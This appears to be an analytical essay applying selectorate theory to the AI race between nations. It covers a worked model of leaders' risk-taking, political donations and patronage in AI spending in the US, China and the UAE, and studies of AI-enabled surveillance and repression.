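No published model of an AI race appears to include a selectorate or a winning coalition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews about ten earlier works on AI races and describes none in which the players are political leaders. In its own model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The risk of disaster rises as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

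The firms in this model have a problem much like a biased leader's. A disaster costs them their profits, but they bear none of the wider damage to society. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of that damage into account. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model does not include presidents or party leaders.

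Some models of war include selectorates, such as Bausch's simulation, and at least one writer has applied selectorate theory to AI. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will reduce the number of supporters that leaders need. The post is about power within countries, not a race between them.

### An illustrative race

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how a leader's stakes could change a country's approach to the race. It is simple enough to solve by hand.

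Two leaders, i and j, each choose a level of risk and a level of effort. Risk, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many safety precautions a leader lets the country skip. (In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, s stood for safety, so a high figure meant the opposite.) Effort, e, is the money and computing power the leader commits. The chance that leader i's country wins is:

1/2 + (s_i − s_j)/2 + (e_i − e_j)/2

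The chance of a disaster is:

(s_i² + s_j²)/2

Because the risks are squared, the first few precautions a leader skips add little to the chance of disaster, while the last few add much more. The chance of disaster is one half if one leader skips every precaution and the other skips none, and disaster is certain if both skip them all.

Winning raises a leader's chance of keeping office by G, and a disaster cuts it by L. Each unit of spending also pleases supporters by b, whatever it does for the race, because it brings them contracts and jobs. Spending has a political cost of e²/2, since taxes and neglected programmes lose support. The leader therefore chooses s and e to make this sum as large as possible:

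G × (chance of winning) − L × (chance of disaster) + be − e²/2

Consider a small increase in risk. It raises the chance of winning by half as much, which is worth G/2 for each unit of risk, and it raises the chance of disaster by s for each unit, which costs L × s. The leader stops where the two are equal:

s = G/(2L), or 1 if G/(2L) is more than 1

A small increase in effort is worth G/2 through the chance of winning and b through the supporters, and it costs e. The leader therefore chooses:

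e = G/2 + b

A leader who cared only about the national interest would replace G and L with V and D. If V is 1 and D is 2, the country's preferred risk is 0.25. The table compares this with the preferred risks of two leaders. One has a large coalition, whose members would notice a victory and be furious about a disaster. The other has a small coalition and can survive almost anything as long as he keeps giving his supporters contracts.

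| Who decides | Gain from winning | Loss from disaster | Reward from spending (b) | Risk (s) | Effort (e) | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 1 | 2 | none | 0.25 | not comparable | 1 |
| Large-coalition leader | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Insulated small-coalition leader | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The table gives no effort for the country because the country spends money on effort, while leaders give up support, so the two are in different units. Risk can still be compared because it depends on a ratio, in which the units cancel.

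A leader's choice of risk depends on the ratio of gain (G) to loss (L), while effort depends on the size of the gain plus the reward from supporters (b). If both G and L double for the large-coalition leader, she still chooses a risk of 0.17, but her effort rises from 0.12 to 0.22. If b doubles for the insulated leader, his effort rises from 0.25 to 0.45 and his risk does not change. A government can therefore be careful or reckless with AI whether it spends a lot on it or a little.

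A leader's political bias is the leader's ratio of gain to loss divided by the country's. The leader takes the country's preferred risk multiplied by this bias, up to a limit of 1. The country's ratio is one half. The large-coalition leader's ratio is one third, so her bias is two thirds and she takes two thirds of the risk the country prefers. The insulated leader's ratio is 1, which gives a bias of 2 and twice the risk the country prefers, up to the limit.

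If these two leaders race each other, the insulated one wins about 73% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 14%. The chance of disaster would be just under 3% with two large-coalition leaders, 25% with two insulated leaders, and 6.25% with two leaders who faithfully served their countries' interests. The faithful leaders would gain nothing from the risk they took, because each country's extra risk would cancel the other's and leave the odds of winning even. Removing political bias would therefore not remove the danger of a race, and in this example two elected leaders who feared disaster more than their countries did would be safer than two faithful ones.

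### How much depends on the numbers

The large-coalition leader is more careful than her country only because the example assumes that voters punish a disaster more than they reward a victory, which a larger coalition does not by itself imply. If her supporters weighed victory against disaster as the country does, G would be 0.3 when L is 0.6, and she would choose a risk of 0.25. The insulated leader would also choose 0.25 if his gain from winning were 0.05 instead of 0.1.

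The account by Debs and Goemans suggests different numbers for a dictator. If his survival depends heavily on the result of the race, G might be 0.3. With a b of 0.2, he would put in effort of 0.35, nearly three times as much as the large-coalition leader. His risk would depend on whether an accident threatened him as much as a defeat, so knowing that he fears losing to a rival is not enough to predict how careful he will be. If a disaster cut his chance of keeping power by 0.9, he would choose a risk of 0.17, the same as the large-coalition leader. If it cut his chance by 0.15, he would skip every precaution.

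The model also assumes that extra effort has no effect on safety, although a larger programme might be more dangerous or might pay for better testing. In the model, leaders choose their risk directly, whereas real heads of government have to work through companies, laws and export controls. G, L and b are assumed. A full selectorate model would derive them from the sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate, and would let supporters desert the leader.

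Each leader's best choices depend only on his or her own G, L and b, not on what the other leader does. This simplifies the math but removes the problem of trust that Katzke and Futerman consider central. A country also gains no advantage from having a reckless leader, because its rival would not back down. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the country behind sometimes sees a small chance to overtake a cautious rival, so it races while the country in front pauses.

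The illustrative race happens only once. Fudenberg and Koh show that when a race continues over time, the threat of a future race can lead both sides to hold back now, provided the risk of disaster is high enough. Firms in their model can also see each other's progress. When firms can hide their latest systems for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. A leader with a short time in office would presumably give less weight to the threat of a future race, although nobody has modelled this.

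Leaders also misjudge their own stakes. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on how dangerous they think uncontrolled AI is, not how dangerous it is. A leader who thought disaster impossible would treat L as zero and take every risk the model allows, while one who thought it would kill him and his family would treat L as enormous, whatever the size of his coalition.

### Leaders with little left to lose

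A leader who is already likely to lose power has less to lose from a disaster. Let q be her chance of keeping office if her country loses the race safely. A disaster can lower this chance by at most q, and a victory can raise it by at most 1 − q. If q is 0.1, then L, the drop caused by a disaster, is at most 0.1. If L is 0.1 and a victory would raise her chance by G = 0.2, the risk she chooses is G/(2L) = 0.2/0.2 = 1.

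If she races against the large-coalition leader in the table and both put in the same effort, she wins about 92% of the time and the chance of disaster is 51%. If she copied her rival's caution, the chance of disaster would be less than 3%. Taking the extra risk adds only about 3.5 percentage points to her chance of keeping office. For her country, with V at 1 and D at 2, it is a loss worth more than half the value of winning the race.

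The effect is strongest when victory would guarantee that she keeps office and disaster would guarantee that she loses it. The risk she chooses is then (1 − q)/(2q), where q is her chance of survival. A leader with a 90% chance of survival chooses a risk of 0.06, and one with a two-thirds chance chooses 0.25, the same as the country's. A leader with a chance of one third or less chooses the maximum risk.

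Political scientists call this behaviour gambling for resurrection. George Downs and David Rocke used the phrase in a 1994 article on why leaders prolong wars. Citizens know less than their leader about whether a war is worthwhile, so they judge by results and remove leaders who do badly. The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting wars that citizens would not want. But once a war is going badly, a leader who makes peace will lose office, and a heavier defeat would leave her little worse off. She has a reason to fight on and hope for a change of luck, even if peace would be better for her country.

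In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans also considers what happens to leaders after they lose office. A harsh dictator can often survive a modest defeat by repressing his opponents, so he has a reason to settle before the defeat becomes a heavy one. Rulers of partly repressive regimes may expect to lose power and be punished further even after a modest defeat. Germany's leaders in the First World War believed that signing a peace agreement would bring them down, and they went on fighting.

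The prospect of a safe retirement could therefore make leaders more careful. In the example above, the leader with a 10% chance of survival has an L of 0.1 because office is all she can lose. Suppose she could also expect a comfortable retirement if she left office in the normal way, but prison after an AI disaster. If that retirement is worth 0.3 in the same units, L rises to 0.4 and her risk falls from 1 to 0.25. A promise of immunity that also covered disasters would leave L at 0.1 and her risk at 1. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when national survival is at stake. A leader's personal stakes are smaller and may be easier to change at home.

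In *Peace Through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans found that, historically, leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. The illustrative model implies the opposite if starting a crisis is like choosing a high s. Downs and Rocke's argument is mainly about leaders who are already losing. An insecure leader at peace may still have much to protect, including the chance to leave office alive and free, and a crisis might give rivals at home an opportunity to remove him.

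Evidence on leaders who cannot run again is also divided. *A model of conflict and leadership* (2022) cites research by Carter, which found that dovish leaders started fewer conflicts when they were term-limited, but term limits made no such difference to hawkish leaders. Garfinkel cites work by Conconi and colleagues in which term limits make democracies more prone to conflict, because leaders no longer have to answer to voters. In the illustrative model, G and L are both zero for a leader who cannot stay in office, so the ratio cannot be used to predict how much risk she would take. That would depend on her reputation, her party's prospects or her own convictions.

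### Testing the idea on AI

No published study appears to have shown that a government's decision on AI fits this pattern. Nobody has compared leaders' chances of keeping office with the accident risks they accepted in AI, and those risks are hard to measure. Spending is easier to observe, but high spending could result from a large G, generous rewards to supporters or an accurate view of the national interest.

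Reckless behaviour would also be difficult to attribute to a leader's political troubles. A state slightly behind a hated rival may cut corners, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, and so could a leader who is about to lose office. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need cases in which a leader's prospects changed while the country's position in the race stayed the same. The United States has had two presidents since it tightened its limits on chip sales to China in 2022, and China has had one leader, so there are very few such cases.

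## AI spending as a reward for supporters

Like defence spending, an AI programme can protect the whole country and enrich the companies that win its contracts. A leader may therefore have two reasons to fund it, and it is impossible to tell from the budget alone which one mattered.

The most obvious way for a leader to reward supporters is with contracts. Permits and exemptions are less obvious because they cost the treasury nothing and appear in no budget, but a company that can open its data centre a year before its competitors may gain more from that than from a grant. A government can also buy shares in a company, which is an ordinary investment at a fair price but a gift to the other shareholders if the government pays too much. These rewards are private goods only if the leader can withhold them. A tax break for every company that builds data centres favours the industry, but a leader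 can't use it to reward one builder and punish another.

If a computing centre would cost $1 billion at a competitive price and a leader gives the contract to supporters for $1.2 billion, the country pays an extra $200 million for the same centre. Ten supporters sharing that money would get $20 million each, while 100 million voters would get $2 each. The supporters keep the money even if the centre stands empty or a rival country builds better AI first.

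In the illustrative race, the term b stands for this kind of reward. If winning became worthless to both leaders, the insulated leader's effort would fall only from 0.25 to 0.2, while the large-coalition leader's would fall from 0.12 to 0.02. No published study appears to have measured b for a real government.

### Signs of favouritism

A supporter profiting from an AI programme does little to show that the spending was a reward, because some company has to build the data centres. Four other kinds of evidence are more useful, though each also has an innocent explanation.

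| Evidence | What favouritism would look like | Why an honest programme might look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding | The leader picks companies without competition | The work is secret, or only one company can do it |
| Beneficiaries | The rules suit one company or family, and similar rivals get less | Few companies work at the frontier |
| Failed projects | Money keeps going to well-connected companies after they fail | New technology often takes several attempts |
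| Technical need | Computing centres stand idle or copy each other | The government is building ahead of demand |

The best evidence that governments use AI spending to reward supporters would compare companies or regions with the same technical merits but different political ties. The timing of donations is weaker evidence, because a company that likes a government's policy has good reason to give money to the politicians behind it after a favourable decision, even if donations played no part in that decision.

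### Donors in the United States

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, MAGA Inc. raised 96% of its funds from donors of $1 million or more. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), a report to the federal election regulator, shows that the committee began 2026 with $304 million, took in another $170 million by 23 November and spent $471 million.

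The Constitution bars Trump from running for president again, so this money could not win him another term, but it could help his allies in Congress and keep his party loyal. Popular Information's *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* quotes Trump calling it "my money that I control", although the law forbids him to control it directly.

Donors do not fit easily into selectorate theory. In the basic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, every member of the selectorate has equal weight, so a person who gives $25 million counts for no more than any other voter. The theory does not predict that a leader who needs millions of votes would favour a few rich people, but such a leader may have a reason to do so because donations help to persuade voters.

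AI investors and executives also set up their own committees. Leading the Future, which Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz support, began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on politicians friendly to AI. According to Fortune (2025), it intended to follow the White House's line on regulation and back candidates from both parties. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

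According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections and Public First spent over $63 million. These are large sums for a single issue, but Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million. The two networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Then they became cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

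Spending on safe seats has little effect on who wins, but it may earn the goodwill of people who will almost certainly be in Congress. Their goodwill is useful to an industry trying to stop a bill, because a bill must pass both chambers, so blocking it in either one is enough.

### What the donors received

Popular Information lists about a dozen cases in which donations to MAGA Inc. were made close in time to favourable decisions. For example, a federal regulator intervened in a lawsuit on the side of Crypto.com 25 days after the company's parent gave $5 million. None of the cases is about AI policy, and Popular Information acknowledges that correlation is not causation. The list also leaves out donors who got nothing, so it cannot show whether giving money improved a company's chances.

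The AI industry's main request was for a single federal standard to replace differing state laws. The leading AI companies, less wealthy start-ups and the Trump administration all pushed for it, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Such a standard would help companies that gave nothing as well as those that gave millions, so it favours the whole industry and is a poor way to reward particular donors. Brockman's stated motive for donating is consistent with this. He said he wanted to shape AI policy and was not acting out of party loyalty, according to a summary of his WIRED interview in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

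The motives of Public First's supporters are also hard to judge, because some of them work for a company that would have to obey the rules they paid to promote. They may believe that AI is dangerous, and they may also expect the rules to cost their competitors more. A contract or exemption that went to one network's donors but not to an equally capable company on the other side would be evidence of favouritism.

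Federal equity investments always go to a specific company. In August 2025 Intel, the American chipmaker, announced that the government would buy about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion. The government did not hold a competition for the investment. But the deal doesn't look much like a gift, because the government used money it had already promised to Intel as grants. Intel's shareholders gave up part of their company for funds they had expected to receive anyway.

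The US government's stake in Intel can be defended on national-interest grounds because few other companies could make the most advanced chips in the United States, which matters if war cuts off supplies from Taiwan. The danger comes later, since an administration that owns part of Intel will find it embarrassing to let the company fail and may press other firms to buy its chips. The evidence of favouritism would be stronger if support continued after Intel had missed its technical targets while better American projects went unfunded.

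It is harder to tell whether faster permits reward supporters. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centre projects that have committed at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. These thresholds favour big companies, but not particular ones. The order also lets several cabinet secretaries add other projects at their discretion, which a leader could use to reward supporters. A list of the added projects, with their owners' donations and the reasons for choosing them, would help show whether this has happened.

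### Voters who object to data centres

Data centres bring construction work and profits to some people and noise, pollution and higher electricity bills to their neighbours. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), a Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities where voters backed restrictions on data centres in November.

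A congressional race in New Jersey shows both pressures on one politician. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican congressman, supported a large data centre in his district. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* reports that one of the developers called his support "critical" and that the project's investors gave money to his campaign. Van Drew later withdrew his public support, and he lost by three points in a district he had won by 17 two years earlier. His earlier support didn't protect the developers from the state's environmental regulator, which fined the site $1.1 million for running gas generators without permits. The developers say they need no permits and are contesting the fine.

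Texas officials had to balance the same pressures. Governor Greg Abbott encouraged data centres to move to the state, then paused all new grid connections during an energy audit, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. They write for More Perfect Union, which campaigns against the industry. Abbott may have been responding to voters or to a strained grid.

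If AI spending loses a leader more support than it wins, b is negative. If b falls from 0.02 to −0.05 for the large-coalition leader in the illustrative race, her effort drops from 0.12 to 0.05. But it is easy to exaggerate how much voters cared. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion column, cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centres ranked only 19th among voters' concerns.

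Trump kept supporting fast AI development as the industry became less popular. The national-interest explanation is that China was close behind. A Commerce Department analysis cited by Axios put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the best American models. With so short a lead, a president might reasonably build first and deal with complaints later. Private companies also pay for most of the construction, so less public money could be wasted.

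Donors wanted the same policy, so that policy cannot show whether the race or their money mattered more. Sales of advanced chips to China are a better test because the two motives can conflict. A government that wanted only to stay ahead would probably restrict sales even if American chipmakers lost revenue, while one that wanted to please chipmakers would probably allow them. The test is still imperfect because some officials think that selling China slightly older chips serves the national interest by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

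### China's chip fund

The Chinese state invests in chips mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. According to TechNode (2023), the fund began in 2014 with 98.7 billion yuan ($14.2 billion) in registered capital, and its first round of investment came to 138.7 billion yuan. Sino IC Capital manages all the fund's assets. The South China Morning Post reports that more than 67% of the money went to foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

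In July 2022 the Communist Party's discipline commission began investigating Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president. *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe* (South China Morning Post) reports that within a month at least five prominent people with links to the fund were under investigation. They included Lu Jun, the former chief executive of Sino IC Capital, whom the party later expelled for taking bribes. The heaviest known punishment went to Zhao Weiguo, who had bought chip companies with borrowed money while chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup. Caixin Global (2025) reports that a court in Jilin province convicted him of corruption and embezzlement and sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve. Courts usually reduce such sentences to life in prison.

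These cases show that people connected to the fund made money from it, but not that Xi Jinping used it to reward supporters. In selectorate theory, the leader decides who receives private goods, whereas fund managers who take bribes are stealing from the leader's programme. A leader who meant them to have the money would not normally send them to prison.

A less charitable explanation is that a ruler may tolerate corruption for years because it keeps officials content and gives him grounds to remove any of them later. Each arrest then frees a valuable job for somebody more loyal. Ding's successor, Zhang Xin, came from the industry ministry and had relevant experience, which doesn't strongly support this explanation, but one appointment is little evidence.

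It is also difficult to judge how the fund chose its projects. After Ding's arrest, Yicai Global's *China's Chip Industry Could Be Shaken Up by State Fund Chief's Probe* quoted people in the industry who doubted that even experts knew which projects deserved money. The fund's concentration on foundries has a technical justification, because China needed factories that could replace foreign ones. After failures and scandals, the government launched a third fund in 2024 that was almost as large as the first two together, but this does not mean that it rescued the projects that had failed.

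Fortune (2024) suggests two reasons for the third fund: some Chinese chipmakers had succeeded, and the United States was trying harder to hold back China's chip industry. The strongest national-interest explanation is that a country whose rival cuts off its chip supply may be better off paying for a wasteful domestic industry than having none. To distinguish this from patronage, researchers could compare the projects that lost funding after 2022 with those that kept it. The fund was serving industrial policy if technical results explain the difference, but it was also serving senior leaders' supporters if failed projects survived when their managers had ties to those leaders.

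### Xi's warning about copying

Chinese provinces compete to build the industries that Beijing favours. At a conference on urban policy in Beijing on 14 and 15 July 2025, Xi complained that new projects were always in AI, computing power, and electric and other new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, put the remark on its front page.

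Provincial governments could reply that they were doing what Beijing had asked. In April 2025 Xi called on the Politburo to make overall plans for building computing infrastructure, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Analysts summarised by Chinascope also attribute the local investment to the central government's encouragement.

Duplicated projects suggest that spending doesn't match technical need. Thirty computing centres may be little more useful to the country than ten, but they provide three times as many construction contracts. If Xi valued AI spending mainly as a reward for supporters, he would have little reason to complain about duplication. His warning fits better with worry about falling prices, excess capacity and trade disputes.

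Provincial officials face different incentives. They may please Beijing by copying its priorities and local companies by paying for the buildings. If a project fails, much of the cost falls on the state banks or on a successor. Patronage could therefore be common in the provinces even if Xi is trying to limit it. This inference is based on how the system works rather than on evidence about AI projects.

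The warning could also have strengthened Xi's control over patronage. If Beijing decides which provinces may build computing centres, it can grant permission to friends and refuse it to others. The national-interest reading implies that projects would survive where electricity is cheap and engineers are plentiful, while the patronage reading implies that they would survive where local leaders have good connections.

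Construction continued in some places. The Jiangsu provincial government reported that by 20 June 2026 the city of Wuxi had 15,619 P of AI computing power, where one P is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and had put 44 industry-specific AI models into use. Wuxi has a large chip industry, so it may be the kind of place where Xi wanted investment to continue. Figures on use would also be better evidence of waste, because capacity doesn't measure how much of the computing power anyone uses.

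### The ruling family in the United Arab Emirates

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, and so belongs to the family whose support the president needs. He is also the country's national security adviser and the head of its largest wealth fund, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *How AI Capital Flows to U.A.E*. He chairs MGX, an AI investment company set up in 2024 with the state investor Mubadala and the technology group G42 as founding partners.

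MGX benefits Tahnoon, a member of the ruling family, whose position gives him influence over billions of dollars and over foreign companies that want some of it. He did not have to compete publicly for the job. But MGX invests much of its money in companies abroad, so it is a poor way to reward builders and merchants at home. If it is a reward, the reward is mostly Tahnoon's control of the fund.

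The strongest argument that the UAE's AI spending serves the national interest is that the country is rich, small and dependent on oil. It can't train enough engineers to compete with the United States or China by itself, so buying shares in foreign AI companies gives it income and some influence over a technology it needs. Putting the security adviser in charge also makes sense if foreign governments treat chips as a security matter. In a ruling family, the president may trust a brother more than anyone else.

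Independent accounts of MGX would help to decide between the two readings, especially if they recorded who receives its profits and how it chooses its investments. The president's response to a serious loss would also help. A president who regarded MGX as a national investment would be more likely to replace its chairman after a run of bad decisions than one who needed the support of the chairman, his brother.

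Tahnoon has also invested in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family partly owns. Weiss (2026) describes a contract, signed by two of Tahnoon's lieutenants four days before Trump took office in January 2025, to buy a 49% stake for $500 million. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities, according to a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee. EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture* reports that World Liberty's spokesman confirmed the sale.

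At the time, Tahnoon was pressing the United States for access to its best AI chips. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. This sequence raises the suspicion that the investment helped secure the chips, but it does not prove a bargain. Trump said he knew nothing about the stake and that his sons handled the business (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake*, 2026).

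American officials also had a national-interest reason to approve the sales, since Abu Dhabi might otherwise build its data centres with Chinese equipment. To test whether the UAE's investment in the Trump family's business influenced the approval, researchers could compare the UAE's terms with those for Gulf states that were equally friendly and able to protect the chips but had made no such investment. Records of who in the administration knew about the stake when it approved the exports would be more direct evidence.

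## AI as a means of staying in power

Even without foreign rivals, a dictator would have reasons to invest in AI. He needs to stop protests from spreading, find out who is plotting against him and pay the police and soldiers who do this work. Software that recognises faces or reads messages could do some of the work more cheaply. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) describes three stages in the history of repression. Rulers relied first on brute force and later on propaganda and censorship. In the newest stage, the state uses AI to predict what individuals will do, then targets rewards and punishments to change their behaviour.

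Spending on this kind of AI can also help a country in the international AI race, because companies that build systems for the police may learn things they can use in other products. Beraja and his co-authors provide unusually direct evidence on both points, but it concerns facial recognition in Chinese police forces, not national leaders or today's most advanced models.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

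The four economists studied whether unrest led Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the software reduced later unrest, and how the contracts affected the companies that won them. Their data on unrest come from GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports around the world, and cover 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts for the names of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition, and found 28,023 contracts with police departments and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

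The economists compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (roughly 18 more reported events), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 more contracts) in the next quarter. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest and fell back after a quarter, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

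A local economic shock could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked only at the unrest that the weather could explain. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city also protest, and thunderstorms have no obvious connection with police budgets. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. The unrest explained by the weather also led to more purchases, with an estimated effect of about 0.38 instead of 0.2. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24, so 0.38 is probably too high.

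Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duty. They would have had little reason to change their hiring if they had bought the software only for show.

### Did the software reduce protest?

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The economists used the weather again, testing whether the conditions that usually bring people onto the streets had less effect where the police already owned a lot of the software. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought cameras, but cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

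This result is less certain than the one about purchases. In two of the four versions of the main test, the reduction of a quarter was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual. Unlike the weather, AI purchases are chosen by the police, and those who bought a lot may have repressed people in other ways too. Allowing for police hiring hardly changed the estimate, and AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals made no significant difference, so the calm probably did not come from a modern, well-run local government. But the economists could not rule out the effects of informers and secret detentions, which do not appear in a database of contracts.

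GDELT also counts only unrest that reaches the news. If police forces that buy facial recognition become better at hiding protests, the database would show a fall in unrest even if there was none. The four economists reply that censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently from one another. Some protests may have moved to other cities or online, which the study was not designed to detect.

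### What the contracts did for companies

The contracts do not state a motive, so the economists inferred one from timing. They counted a contract as politically motivated if a security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. In the two years after its first such contract, a company released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

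One likely reason is that companies working for the police may receive huge amounts of video from street cameras, and can use what they learn from it in products for shops or banks. To check whether the benefit came simply from winning a government contract, the economists compared these companies with others that had won contracts from non-security agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors also released about 10 more products than this group. The gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant once the economists adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, although it remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest. They argue that adjusting for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, because money is one of the things a contract provides.

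Police contractors were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. This estimate rests on few cases, since the 7,837 companies had only 176 export deals in total. Companies that never won a contract did not release fewer products, so the police contracts do not seem to have drawn talent or customers away from them.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they do not claim that AI is the main source of the Chinese government's stability or that repression is the main reason for the success of China's AI industry. They note that new software products are usually small improvements, and that they could not tell whether facial recognition drew resources away from other kinds of AI. Police video may also help chatbots much less, since they learn mainly from text. The study therefore supports the claim that domestic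 control helped China's facial recognition industry, but does not establish that it has brought China closer to AGI.

### Selling surveillance abroad

The same four economists extended their work to other countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They collected company announcements and news reports of surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021 and found 1,488 deals among the 100 largest economies. China had 238 of them, with 83 countries, and the United States had 211, with 57 countries.

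The economists compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to account for some countries trading more than others. On this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The figure barely changed when they controlled for Chinese aid. The difference for American exports was close to zero.

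Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, but mature democracies were not. The autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. Chinese police departments behaved similarly, though this isn't independent confirmation, because the same team did both studies and used GDELT's figures on unrest in both. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the fairness of elections, but the technology did not necessarily cause it, because a government that wanted to weaken the opposition might both buy cameras and rig elections.

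The data are broad, including sales between private companies and a deal involving Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. American companies may also keep quiet about sales to dictators, but the comparison between China and other exporters changed little when the economists left out the United States.

Democracies also buy a lot of surveillance AI. In Beraja and colleagues' data, the average mature democracy had about 18 deals and the average autocracy or weak democracy had between eight and nine, partly because democracies tend to be richer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom, a Chinese policing platform and Sfera, a Russian system. The researchers expected the features that make abuse possible to vary widely with the type of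 government, but they found the same features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. These included weak rules against misuse and staff who neglected the human checks meant to limit the software. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so their findings may not apply to more secret ones.

In a democracy, a surveillance system reduces the size of the winning coalition, and so the number of votes a leader needs, only if the government uses it against opponents, journalists or voters, and courts and legislatures allow it.

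### Needing fewer supporters

Facial recognition mainly protects a ruler from the public. More capable AI might also reduce the number of people whose cooperation he needs. Loyal generals and ministers are of little use to him if soldiers and officials don't obey them. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after an elite Soviet unit balked at storming the Russian parliament. A ruler with armed machines and automated offices could do without many of these soldiers and officials, which would shrink the winning coalition (W).

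This is a forecast, and no government has yet shown that it can be done. The fall in police hiring in China is at most a small step in that direction, because patrol officers rarely belong to a winning coalition and the police still needed people to interpret what the software found.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers of very fast progress in AI, alongside the risk that whoever controls superintelligence will seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and institutions still make decisions at their usual speed. They think agreements to share power are feasible only before this happens. They also suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and giving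 many parties access to the best AI.

In the worked example from selectorate theory, a ruler has revenue of 1 million and a selectorate of 1,000. If automation reduced the coalition he needs from 100 supporters to 10, his spending on public goods would fall from about 19,600 to 1,100, while each remaining supporter's private reward would rise from about 200 to 1,100. The ruler would also keep more for himself, and the loyalty norm would become stronger.

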